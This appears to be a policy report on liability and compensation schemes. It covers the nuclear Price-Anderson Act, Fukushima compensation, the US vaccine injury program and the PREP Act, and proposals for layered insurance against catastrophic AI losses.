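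Suppose the owner of the failed reactor has $10 billion in assets and $500 million in insurance. After a $50 billion accident, victims could collect at most $10.5 billion from the owner under ordinary law, compared with about $16.3 billion under the Act. The owner's assets and insurance total less than the cap, so the formula gives a subsidy of zero. But the owner still gains a great deal, because it owes $165.9 million in premiums instead of losing its $10 billion in assets, and other reactor owners pay most of the rest. Rothwell's argument is weaker if victims could also have sued a large reactor manufacturer, whose assets the cap also protects.

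The industry pool may also be worth less than it appears. Using a steep discount rate of 12 percent, the Union of Concerned Scientists calculated that the $12.7 billion available in 2010 had a present value of $8.5 billion, because owners would pay over about seven years. It also pointed out that separate limited liability companies owned nearly 30 percent of reactors in 2004. Insurers require guarantees from the parent companies, but no court has tested them.

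The Union of Concerned Scientists doubts the low estimates of the subsidy because the industry has fought for half a century to keep it, and suggests that the cap's main value may be that it makes borrowing cheaper. That seems right, because the formula measures average losses, while lenders and suppliers also care about the risk of ruin. A valve maker that earns $1 million from a reactor might refuse the order over a tiny chance of a claim that would destroy the company, even if its expected loss were only a few hundred dollars.

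Insurers also charge for that kind of uncertainty. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, reports in its guide *Liability for Nuclear Damage* that insurers have suggested they could add $10 billion to $15 billion of catastrophe cover for 0.1 to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, that is $8 million to $16 million a year, at least 13 times the budget office's estimate for all damage above the cap. Insurers would also want a narrower definition of nuclear damage and a shorter period for injury claims.

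### Whether the cap let the industry grow

Industry, government and critics mostly agree that the cap mattered. The Congressional Research Service calls the limits crucial to establishing commercial nuclear power in the 1950s and says the industry still considers them a prerequisite for new reactors. A New Brunswick Power vice president said in 1994 that Canada's C$75 million cap had been a prerequisite for building the utility's Point Lepreau plant. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Nuclear Power as Taxpayer Patronage*, a critical study, ranks the cap among the subsidies most important to the industry's viability.

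Much of this evidence comes from companies that wanted the protection and had a strong reason to say they needed it. The suppliers' statements are the most believable, because suppliers had little to gain from any one plant and could lose everything. In the *Duke Power* case, several suppliers, not the utility, insisted on the Act's protection. Those suppliers needed protection from lawsuits, which channeling can provide without capping what the operator owes.

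The cap was only one of many kinds of government help. The U.S. Navy had paid to develop the type of reactor that most utilities bought, and the Atomic Energy Commission enriched the uranium. State regulators generally let utilities recover the cost of a plant from their customers, with a return for investors. When some plants later proved too expensive once utilities faced competition, customers had to pay off the remaining costs. Earth Track, which studies energy subsidies, puts the industry's past subsidies at more than 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 140 percent of the average wholesale price of power from 1960 to 2008. The Union of Concerned Scientists' highest estimate of the cap's value is about a third of that total.

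The cap did not keep the industry growing either. It stayed in force after Three Mile Island in 1979, but utilities proposed no new reactors for decades. Construction costs were a much larger problem than liability. The Congressional Budget Office found that 75 reactors built between 1966 and 1986 cost, on average, about three times what utilities had forecast, excluding interest. For a 1,000-megawatt plant, the overrun comes to roughly $2 billion in 2006 dollars. By comparison, the corrected estimate of the old cap's subsidy, $13.3 million a year, adds up to $532 million over 40 years. In 2008 the budget office expected electricity from a new nuclear plant to cost about 30 percent more than electricity from coal or gas, even with the cap.

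The history is consistent with the view that the cap helped suppliers and lenders enter the business in the 1950s but made little difference once plants became too expensive to build. It can't show how many reactors companies would have built with channeling alone, because Congress never offered them that choice.

Heyes adds that needing a subsidy does not justify getting one. Vice President Dick Cheney had said that nobody would invest in nuclear plants without the Act. Heyes accepts that this might be true, but asks why the plants are worth building if investors will not bear their risks. One possible answer is that nuclear power's competitors also leave costs to the public. Heyes and Liston-Heyes put the uncovered accident risk in Canada at typically less than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and cite a study that put the environmental damage from coal plants with scrubbers at 3.5 cents. The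 Congressional Budget Office considered a charge on carbon dioxide a more efficient way to correct for such costs than a subsidy to nuclear power.

### Unlimited liability in Germany, Switzerland and Japan

Several countries do not cap nuclear operators' liability, but all of them require operators to have only a limited amount of money available for claims. Germany, which closed its last reactors in 2023, required €2.5 billion of financial security for each plant, of which insurance supplied €256 million. Switzerland requires €1.2 billion of cover. The World Nuclear Association reports that the Swiss state had to provide part of this cover, for a premium, because international reinsurers could not supply enough.

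Japan's experience suggests that a nuclear industry can grow without a formal liability cap if suppliers are safe from claims and operators expect the state to help. Japanese operators have faced unlimited liability since 1961, and they had 54 reactors by the time of the Fukushima accident. But Japanese law also channels all claims to the operator, which gave suppliers the protection that American suppliers had demanded. The law also promised government help, of no fixed amount, if damage exceeded the operator's required cover. Germany and Switzerland are poor tests of whether an industry can grow without a cap because they removed theirs in the 1980s, after utilities had built or started most of their reactors.

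Unlimited liability worked as intended after a smaller accident. In 1999 an uncontrolled nuclear reaction at a fuel plant in Tokai-mura caused damage far beyond the plant's insurance. Insurers paid ¥1 billion, and the parent company, Sumitomo, which could afford it, paid the other ¥13.5 billion.

### Who paid for Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), the owner of the Fukushima plant, could not pay all the compensation for the accident itself. The law required it to have ¥120 billion of cover. By late 2025, evacuees had received more than ¥11 trillion (about $70 billion at 2025 exchange rates), over 90 times as much. That figure does not include the cost of dismantling the reactors.

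The government could have excused Tepco from liability, because the law has an exception for a grave natural disaster "of an exceptional character." Instead, the government left the company liable and kept it in business. In 2011 it set up a public body to give Tepco the money for compensation. The state finances this body with special bonds that can be cashed as needed, up to a limit that has since risen to ¥13.5 trillion. In 2012 the state put ¥1 trillion into Tepco and took majority control.

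Tepco and Japan's other nuclear utilities repay the money through yearly contributions, so Japan in effect created an industry pool after the accident. Japan's Board of Audit reported in 2022 that repayment could take up to 42 years and that Tepco's own yearly contribution had fallen from ¥70 billion to ¥40 billion. At ¥40 billion a year, Tepco would repay only ¥1.7 trillion over 42 years, so most of the money would have to come from other sources, including the other utilities.

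Taxpayers bear a further cost because the state charges Tepco no interest. At an interest rate of 2 percent, equal payments over 42 years are worth about two-thirds of the sum advanced. Japan's pool of private nuclear insurers refused to renew Tepco's policy when it expired in January 2012, so Tepco had to deposit ¥120 billion in its place.

The World Nuclear Association blames much of the cost on the government, which kept people out of areas with low radiation and paid them generously. It adds that the far more numerous tsunami victims received less than half as much in total. The trade body has an interest in making nuclear accidents look cheaper, but its point matters for estimates of rare, very large losses, because the cost of a disaster depends partly on what officials decide afterward, and engineering studies of a reactor can't predict that.

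Unlimited liability still had some value in Japan, where Tepco's shareholders lost control of the company and the state has a claim on its earnings for decades. An American owner would owe only its premiums unless Congress passed a new tax. But the victims received ¥11 trillion because the state advanced the money, and without it, a right to sue Tepco for that sum would have been worth far less.

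Unlimited liability could deter Tepco only up to the amount the company had to lose, and the prospect of a rescue weakened even that deterrent. A firm that expects a government bailout has less reason to prevent a disaster, an effect Trout calls charity hazard. Removing the cap for a company too important to close may therefore change who owes the money on paper more than how carefully the company behaves.

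## How the vaccine injury program replaced most lawsuits

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to prepare for an accident that might never happen. When it passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986, families were already filing more than 200 lawsuits a year over a single vaccine. An insurer could have paid any one of these claims, but nobody could predict how many more would follow or which ones a court would accept.

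### The swine flu campaign of 1976

Vaccine makers had worried about lawsuits since *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), when a federal appeals court made Wyeth pay for a Texas girl's polio because nobody had warned her parents that the vaccine could, very rarely, cause the disease. Wyeth had sent a written warning with the vaccine to the state health department, but the warning never reached the parents. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) observes that a skeptical reader could take this case and a similar one to mean that manufacturers would pay for every injury a vaccine caused, however well they had made and labeled it.

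In January 1976, an official at the Center for Disease Control (CDC) warned in a memo that liability might drive vaccine makers out of business, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). That month, a swine flu virus began infecting soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one soldier died in February. The virus appeared identical to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and the government decided to vaccinate nearly the whole country.

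*Legislation*, a chapter of the same book, describes the negotiations with insurers. In July, American insurers were willing to cover the first $12.5 million of each manufacturer's losses, for high fees, but no American or foreign insurer would cover losses above that. On July 30 the American insurers withdrew. Their representative blamed new court doctrines and an incalculable number of spurious claims, which would cost money to defend. He did not argue that the vaccine was dangerous. The manufacturers had enough vaccine in vats for 100 million doses but went no further without liability protection.

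Members of Congress suspected the companies of exploiting an emergency. Then an unexplained lung disease broke out among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. For a few days swine flu seemed a possible cause, and Congress passed a law within two weeks.

The law required injured people to bring their claims against the federal government instead of the manufacturer. The government could recover its money only from a manufacturer that had been negligent or had broken its contract. For all other claims, the law worked like an indemnity with no upper limit. Insurers willingly covered the small risk that remained and kept $8.5 million in premiums.

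More than 45 million people received the vaccine, but the virus did not return. About 1 in 100,000 recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By December 1978 people had filed more than 3,000 claims totaling about $3.16 billion, according to *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* by GAO, Congress's auditors. Five years later the government had paid just over $73 million, or less than $2 for each person vaccinated.

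The government helped keep the cases manageable by accepting liability, without proof of negligence, for anyone whose Guillain-Barré syndrome began within 10 weeks of the shot. It used that period because a CDC study had found a higher rate of the disorder during it. The government contested nearly all other claims and usually won. The National Research Council found only six people not covered by this rule who had won any money in court. One of them, who had learned of her illness six months after her vaccination, won $324,276 on the testimony of a biochemist whose theories several other courts had rejected, after the government's lawyer failed to object in time.

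### The lawsuits over the DTP vaccine

The 1976 law covered one vaccine for one season, so manufacturers of ordinary childhood vaccines still had to defend themselves against lawsuits. Parents blamed the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) for disabilities and developmental delays in their children. Its makers faced nine suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s.

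Two of the three American manufacturers of the DTP vaccine stopped making it. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and when it had production problems in 1984, the country ran short. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts this history in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), the main ruling on the 1986 act.

In 1984, four vaccine manufacturers told the National Research Council that they had spent only $2 million on settlements and about $1.8 million on legal defense over the previous decade. But they had 166 suits pending, and about 65 more were filed within a year. Plaintiffs were asking for several million dollars each. Losing all 231 cases at even $2 million each would have cost $462 million.

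In principle, a manufacturer still owed nothing for a vaccine it had made and labeled properly, but juries did not always agree. In 1984 an Idaho jury awarded $1.1 million against Lederle on the theory that it could have sold a safer pertussis vaccine, and a Kansas jury awarded $10 million over a polio vaccine, including $8 million in punitive damages. The National Research Council worried that a few such verdicts could end production of a vaccine even if most juries sided with the manufacturer.

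Liability also raised prices. Lederle's DTP vaccine reached $11.40 a dose in 1986. A manufacturer that adds the cost of lawsuits to its price in effect sells every buyer insurance along with the vaccine. Manning (1996), in *Is the Insurance Aspect of Producer Liability Valued by Consumers?*, tested whether parents thought that insurance was worth the money and found that they apparently did not. Manning estimated that by 1985 the change in liability had reduced the number of children properly immunized with the DTP and polio vaccines by about 1 million.

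### A claim under the 1986 act

Hannah Bruesewitz received a DTP shot in April 1992, when she was six months old, and began having seizures within 24 hours. Her case passed through almost every stage of the program before the Supreme Court decided it in 2011.

A claim begins with a petition to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not the manufacturer. Medical reviewers at the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) examine the records, and Justice Department lawyers represent the government. Until this process is over, the injured person generally cannot sue the manufacturer, or whoever gave the shot, for more than $1,000. Hannah's parents filed in April 1995.

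A special master, an officer of the court who works much like a judge, then decides what caused the injury. The easiest way to win is through the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon after the shot each should appear. If the injury and its timing match the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves that something else did. The table works like the 10-week rule from the swine flu cases but covers 16 vaccines.

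People whose injuries do not match the table have to prove causation themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), courts require a medical theory that connects the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. No claimant has to show that the manufacturer was careless or the vaccine defective.

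Congress wanted decisions within 240 days. Cases now take two to three years on average, partly because the law allows only eight special masters, who had more than 3,400 petitions pending in September 2025. Hannah's case took more than seven years. Her parents argued that her seizure disorder was a table injury, and the special master disagreed. The program still paid $126,800 for their legal fees and costs, because it covers reasonable fees for unsuccessful claims brought in good faith. Lawyers may not charge their clients anything more.

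If Hannah had won, the award would have covered medical care, rehabilitation, special education and lost earning capacity, with no limit on the total. The program does cap compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000, and it pays a fixed $250,000 for a death (HRSA, 2025). It pays no punitive damages.

The claimant can then either accept the judgment, which ends any right to sue over the injury, or reject it, give up any award, and go to an ordinary court. A claimant can also leave the program if 240 days pass without a decision. By the Justice Department's count, 99.8 percent of successful claimants had accepted their awards by the time of *Bruesewitz*. Hannah's parents had no award to give up, and in 2005 they sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle.

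A tax on vaccines pays for the awards and the lawyers. It also pays for running the program, in amounts that Congress appropriates. The tax is 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so a dose that prevents three diseases is taxed $2.25. A new vaccine enters the program only after the CDC has recommended it for routine use in children or pregnant women, Congress has taxed it, and the health secretary has added it to the table.

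### What the program has paid

By August 1, 2026, people had filed about 30,100 petitions, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). The program had decided 26,670 of them and compensated 13,310, or about half of those decided. It had paid $5.02 billion to claimants and $650 million in lawyers' fees and costs.

Lawyers have received about 11 percent of the money over the life of the program, far less than the roughly 40 percent that went to expenses after Three Mile Island. But their share is rising and reached 31 percent in fiscal year 2025, mainly because awards have become smaller. The average award fell from about $926,000 in 2000 to about $138,000 in 2025.

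The program now handles a different kind of case than Congress had in mind. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counted 1,869 petitions over about 17 months, 94 percent of them filed by adults. Nearly two-thirds of the decided cases filed from 2006 through 2024 involve the flu vaccine. In 2017 the government added shoulder injuries caused by the injection itself to the program's injury table. These claims are easier to settle than a dispute over a child's brain damage, and about 85 percent of the cases in Pearlman's count ended in compensation.

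An award does not necessarily mean that a vaccine caused the injury. In about 60 percent of compensated cases, the government settled without accepting that the vaccine was the cause. Even if vaccines caused the injury in every compensated case, such injuries would be rare. Manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses of covered vaccines from 2006 through 2024, and 11,050 people who filed petitions in those years received compensation. HRSA rounds this to one person per million doses, though its own figures give nearly two.

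Over those 19 years the fund spent about $3.7 billion, or 66 cents per dose, which a tax of at least 75 cents a dose could cover. The program can pay unlimited medical expenses without a government backstop because the losses are small and steady, and almost everyone who might be injured contributes to the fund.

### *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* and the incentive to make safer vaccines

Hannah's parents argued that Lederle should have sold a vaccine with a safer design. Whether they could sue on that ground depended on one sentence in the 1986 act, which frees a manufacturer from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and came with proper directions and warnings.

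Six justices held that the sentence rules out every claim about a vaccine's design. Justice Antonin Scalia read "unavoidable" to mean unavoidable for the vaccine as designed. He reasoned that a different design could always have avoided a side effect, so the word would mean nothing if a court could ask whether a better design was possible. Product liability law recognizes defects in manufacture, warnings and design, and Congress had mentioned only the first two.

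He also relied on the bargain behind the act, in which manufacturers accepted a tax on their product and expected protection from lawsuits in return. He reasoned that claims about design are the most speculative kind, so a law that taxed manufacturers but still allowed those claims would hardly have brought them back to the market.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought Congress had protected a manufacturer only when no feasible alternative would have avoided the side effect at a similar cost and with similar benefits. She pointed out that 13 words of the sentence had no effect under the majority's reading, and Scalia conceded that they were unnecessary. Justice Stephen Breyer, who voted with the majority, said the question of wording was close.

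Sotomayor's larger concern was that the ruling left "a regulatory vacuum" in which no one would make manufacturers improve their vaccines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether the vaccine a company submits is safe and effective. It does not ask whether the company could have designed a better one, or require it to keep up with later science. Competition adds little pressure because most childhood vaccines have only one or two manufacturers.

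The majority replied that Congress had given this job to federal agencies. The act directs the health secretary to promote vaccines with fewer side effects and requires companies and doctors to report adverse reactions, and the FDA can withdraw a vaccine's license. Sotomayor answered that none of this legally requires a manufacturer to improve its design.

Her argument about incentives is the stronger one, even if the majority read the statute correctly. The vaccine tax is flat, so a company saves nothing on it by making its product safer. The remaining incentives come from the FDA, the company's reputation and the government's choice of which vaccines to recommend. These can be enough. In the 1990s, after the act had already moved most injury claims to the fund, American manufacturers replaced the old DTP vaccine with one that causes fewer reactions. But design suits were still possible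 then, so the change is only weak evidence of what happens without them.

### The PREP Act and its countermeasures fund

Covid vaccines are outside the program and come under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act (PREP Act) of 2005, which protects companies from lawsuits when they supply vaccines, drugs and equipment in a declared emergency. A person who rejects an award under the vaccine program can still sue over a manufacturing defect or an inadequate warning, but the PREP Act blocks nearly all suits except those for willful misconduct. Injured people can apply instead to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which HRSA also runs.

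The table compares the two. The figures for the countermeasures fund come from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

| | Vaccine injury program, August 2026 | Countermeasures fund, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | About 30,100 | 14,760 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
| Found eligible for compensation | 13,310 (50%) | 149 (2%) |
| Claimants paid | 13,283 awards | 90 |

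ABC News' *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* reports that, at the time of an earlier GAO count, the fund had paid 51 people a total of nearly $6.5 million. The vaccine program pays claimants that much in about 17 days. Most of the $6.5 million was for injuries from the 2009 H1N1 flu vaccine.

Some of the difference in acceptance rates must come from the claims themselves. People reported a very large number of injuries after Covid vaccination, many of which the vaccine may not have caused, and the fund has rejected some claims because medical records were missing. Still, Congress gave companies the most protection for the products with the shortest safety record, and a program that accepts 2 percent of claims gives an injured person much less in exchange for the right to sue than one that accepts half.

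### Supply and new vaccines

The clearest sign that the 1986 act worked is the fall in the price of the DTP vaccine. Some years after the act, the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter, reported testimony by a Lederle executive that the company had cut its price four times, from $11.40 to $5.41 a dose, because lawsuits had declined and the compensation program existed. Including the tax, then $4.56 a dose, buyers paid $9.97, about 13 percent less than in 1986. Lederle had an interest in praising the program, but companies don't usually halve their prices for political reasons.

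The evidence on supply is more mixed. The last major DTP manufacturer, whose possible exit was the urgent problem in 1986, stayed in the market, but the act did not bring back competition. The National Research Council had found in 1985 that the country depended on single companies for several vaccines, and Wyeth told the Supreme Court in 2010 that most routine childhood vaccines still had only one or two makers. Lawsuits cannot have been the only reason companies left, because companies had been leaving for two decades by 1985, and DTP makers had faced only nine suits from 1978 through 1981.

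It is even harder to tell whether the act encouraged new vaccines. The program now covers vaccines against chickenpox, rotavirus and human papillomavirus, none of which American children could get in 1986. Companies might have developed them anyway, since the science was advancing and a federal recommendation creates a large market. The act probably helped by removing one reason not to invest, but one cannot infer how much from the vaccines that followed.

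### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The health secretary can change the injury table by regulation, which can matter as much as changing the tax. These changes can be political. The outgoing administration removed shoulder injuries, which had been added in 2017, in January 2021, and its successor reversed the decision.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before he became health secretary, now has this power. The Congressional Research Service notes press speculation that he may add autism or other conditions to the table, though opponents could challenge the change in court. About 5,000 families claimed in earlier proceedings that vaccines caused autism, and the special masters rejected the link in every case they had decided by 2011. At the program's average award of $378,000, 5,000 such claims would cost $1.9 billion, or about nine years of its current spending. Children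 who need lifelong care would probably receive more than the average.

Kennedy has so far concentrated on vaccine recommendations and collecting injury reports. The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, a Reuters story from October 2026, describes a new federal clinic for people who report health problems after vaccination and a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries. He had earlier dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC stopped recommending several vaccines, including the flu vaccine, for all children, but in March a federal court blocked key parts of the changes.

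Congress could also allow more special masters, apply the tax automatically to every newly recommended vaccine, or move covid vaccines into the program. As of March 2026, people had filed almost 11,000 covid vaccine claims with the countermeasures fund, about eight times the number of petitions the vaccine program receives in a year.

### A no-fault fund for AI

A similar fund for AI that paid fixed kinds of claims under fixed rules would remove much of insurers' uncertainty about what courts will do. Insurers left the vaccine market in 1976 because of that uncertainty, even though the expected medical harm was small, and insurers who now hesitate to cover AI have some of the same worries. But the vaccine program works because of several features of vaccines that general-purpose AI models lack.

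Vaccine makers need a license that specifies how they must make each vaccine and what warnings they must give, and more than 90 federal regulations cover manufacturing. The economists Philipson, Sun and Goldman argue that limiting damages can make people better off when the FDA already requires more spending on safety than the threat of lawsuits would, because lawsuits then raise the price without making the product safer. The United States has no comparable approval process for AI models, so this argument does not apply to them. The vacuum Sotomayor described would be larger for AI, because a law that ended most lawsuits would remove one of the few financial reasons developers have to be careful.

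The vaccine program can also establish who was exposed, because medical records show which vaccine someone received and on what day. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model involved and may be unable to find out which one it was. A fund could pay such victims without identifying the model, just as the vaccine fund pays without finding that a manufacturer was careless, but it would still need a way to distinguish losses caused by AI from ordinary fraud and hacking.

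The injury table spares claimants from having to prove causation individually, but it depends on a record of past injuries. Epidemiologists could link Guillain-Barré syndrome to the swine flu vaccine because they knew roughly how common it was among people who had not had the shot. A similar record would be hard to build for AI, because developers release new models every few months, and one model can give bad medical advice, help someone commit fraud and write faulty software for a factory. Officials could list a few familiar harms, but the harms that worry people most have not happened yet. Claims outside the table would need individual proof of causation, which would bring back much of the cost and delay of a lawsuit.

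A single large AI disaster could also exhaust a fund like the vaccine program's. At its 2025 rate of spending, the vaccine fund would take 484 years to pay out $100 billion. A larger levy would not solve the problem by itself. If a $100 billion AI disaster had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a levy of $1 billion a year would match the expected cost. But if the disaster happened in the tenth year, the fund would hold only $10 billion plus interest, and someone else would have to pay the rest. The vaccine fund doesn't have this problem because it covers thousands of unrelated injuries, which average out from year to year.

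The vaccine model fits some narrower uses of AI quite well, such as reading medical scans. A system that reads scans can go through FDA review, hospitals know which patients it examined, and researchers can compare its errors with those of doctors. A fee per scan could pay for missed diagnoses. Unlike the flat vaccine tax, the fee could rise with each system's error rate to create an incentive to reduce errors. For catastrophic losses, AI proposals have mostly borrowed from the nuclear scheme instead.

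## Proposals for a layered liability scheme for AI

In 1957 the available insurance would have paid for less than 1 percent of the property damage from a catastrophic reactor accident. AI developers face a gap at least as wide. OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which would pay 0.3 percent of a $100 billion loss. The $300 million figure appears in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The study puts the limit on specialist AI policies for other companies at $25 million to $50 million.

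### Whether AI has the gap that nuclear power had

Most business insurance policies predate generative AI and don't mention it, so they cover some AI losses by default. Insurers call this silent coverage. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, it makes up more than 90 percent of their exposure to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision.

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed to exclude AI from their coverage in 2026, and by April state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80 percent of such requests from large insurers' subsidiaries. W.R. Berkley's wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose coverage for a claim merely because the plaintiff alleged that it had used AI.

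CSIS calls this a retreat, but approval only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, and AIG says it has no current plans to do so. The study reproduces a table of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of business insurance that marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This count overstates the gap in coverage, because a company needs only one policy to cover each risk. Cyber insurance still covers privacy breaches that involve AI, and general liability insurance still covers physical injuries.

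Insurers have good reasons to hesitate. AI claims so far range from C$812, which Air Canada owed after its chatbot invented a refund policy, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. An insurer can't easily check how a customer uses AI. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurance depends on losses that mostly happen at different times.

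The insurance law scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect these fears to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they point out that existing policies already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and they predict that explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Abraham and Sharkey want courts to consider each kind of harm separately, because trouble insuring one kind need not affect the others.

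CSIS replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Silent coverage can also prove worthless. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about ordinary losses, since several insurers began selling explicit AI cover in 2025 and 2026 without federal help. But their precedent is a poor guide to catastrophes, because a single $100 billion loss would be six times the size of the American cyber insurance business.

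Unlike the utilities and suppliers of 1957, AI developers went ahead without protection. Anthropic is paying its settlement from its own funds, and it and OpenAI have reportedly explored setting up captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive brings in little outside money unless it buys reinsurance.

Developers also shift much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the last 12 months of fees, except for intellectual property claims. These customers, if anyone, resemble the reluctant nuclear suppliers of 1957. In one survey, about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed AI projects because they worried about errors. Even so, business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025.

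So a government layer is hard to justify as a way to get the industry started. A better justification is that insurers might withdraw after a disaster. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, recalls that insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then cut back terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Banks often require such cover for their loans, so major construction projects and commercial aviation stopped until the government stepped in. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output if insurers pulled out in the same way and investors and customers lost confidence. That estimate is a worst case based on studies of cyberattacks.

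### Trout's scheme for "Critical AI Occurrences"

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes the most developed liability rules. They would apply only to "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The definition might use a dollar threshold, particular technical failures, kinds of threat such as biological weapons, or damage to critical infrastructure. The term would work like "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" in the Price-Anderson Act.

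Trout assigns these losses to the model's developer because the developer can usually prevent them most cheaply. According to research cited in the paper, a model's operator can do less to prevent harm as the model becomes more autonomous, or as the developer comes to know more about it than the operator does.

The developer would be strictly liable. It could still argue that victims had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage, but it could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful. Trout expects this to make court decisions more predictable and reduce litigation.

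Geistfeld (2026) objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability can leave the people it protects worse off if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth. Manning found something similar with vaccines, where parents apparently did not value the insurance built into the price. The objection seems weaker for a catastrophe, because many victims would never have bought the product and so would not be paying for the developer's insurance.

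Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer. The same channeling protects nuclear suppliers, and it helps insurers too, because one disaster can't lead to claims under a dozen different companies' policies. The developer might still recover money from others afterward, because exclusive liability typically governs only whom victims may sue, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes.

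Insurance would be compulsory, partly because developers could not pay for the largest losses themselves. Trout adds that the most successful developer is likely to be one that most underestimates the dangers, since worry would have slowed it down. Even a founder who dismisses a remote disaster would have to pay a premium that is due this year. Compulsion also stops safer developers from dropping out and leaving insurers with only the riskiest customers.

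A layered scheme works only if the law holds developers liable for the harm they do. The Institute for Law & AI made this point in comments on California's draft report on frontier AI. Without that liability, an insurance requirement won't fix the problem, because premiums will no longer track the risk.

Insurers may also refuse to sell the coverage. If developers don't form their own insurer, Trout proposes that the government more or less force insurers to offer it through a joint underwriting company, a dedicated pool, like American Nuclear Insurers, for risks that no insurer will cover alone.

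Finally, Trout would cap what the developer owes. Besides the argument about bankruptcy, Trout claims that rare, extremely large potential losses have little effect on safety spending. A cap much above $200 billion would therefore make developers do less without making them more careful.

The paper gives no evidence for this claim, whose truth depends on what safety measures are available. Suppose a measure costs $1.5 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. A developer whose liability is capped at $200 billion would save $1 billion a year in expected damages, so it would not adopt the measure. If the catastrophe did as much damage as the coronavirus pandemic, an estimated $16 trillion, the measure would save society an expected $80 billion a year. Trout's claim holds only if no such measures exist, and nobody knows enough about AI safety to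 rule them out.

Less activity isn't necessarily bad either, since strict liability is meant to discourage activities that do more harm than good. Trout answers that AI may bring large benefits that developers can't charge for, which justifies keeping premiums affordable. But a liability cap is a poor way to reward developers for those benefits, because it is worth most to the developer most likely to cause a catastrophe.

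### Adding a government layer

Trout's rules cover losses that private insurers could bear. For larger losses, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory federal indemnity. Anyone who trained a model above a threshold of "effective compute," meaning the number of calculations adjusted for better algorithms, would pay a risk-based fee for each training run. Trout prefers this to reinsurance because the government would deal with the developer directly instead of through an insurer. Trout concedes that governments could not pay damages for human extinction either, so the fee could only discourage developers from risking it.

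Henson starts from similar premises but proposes a broader scheme. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson 2024) argues for strict liability on the ground that AI's makers admit they don't know what it can do. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson 2025) then proposes insurance based on Price-Anderson. The proposal includes its own pricing model because, in Henson's view, AI losses can't be priced by the usual methods.

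The case for federal money is weakest for two of Henson's examples, autonomous vehicles and software that assesses medical risks. Car crashes happen one at a time and soon produce the claims data that insurers need to set prices in the usual way. A federal program might replace coverage that private insurers could sell.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) separates the layers more clearly. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure rare, very large losses. The precedents include nuclear power as well as terrorism, crop and flood insurance.

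Stetler's pool would pay claims regularly, unlike the nuclear pool, which has never paid anything, so the industry would gain experience in handling them. However, if the pool is for routine losses, the industry has no collective layer to pay for a catastrophe before the government does.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, proposes that industry pay for losses before the government does. It estimates that private markets could bear catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain. For larger losses, it suggests a mutual insurer owned jointly by the frontier developers, with a government backstop for losses beyond what the mutual could cover.

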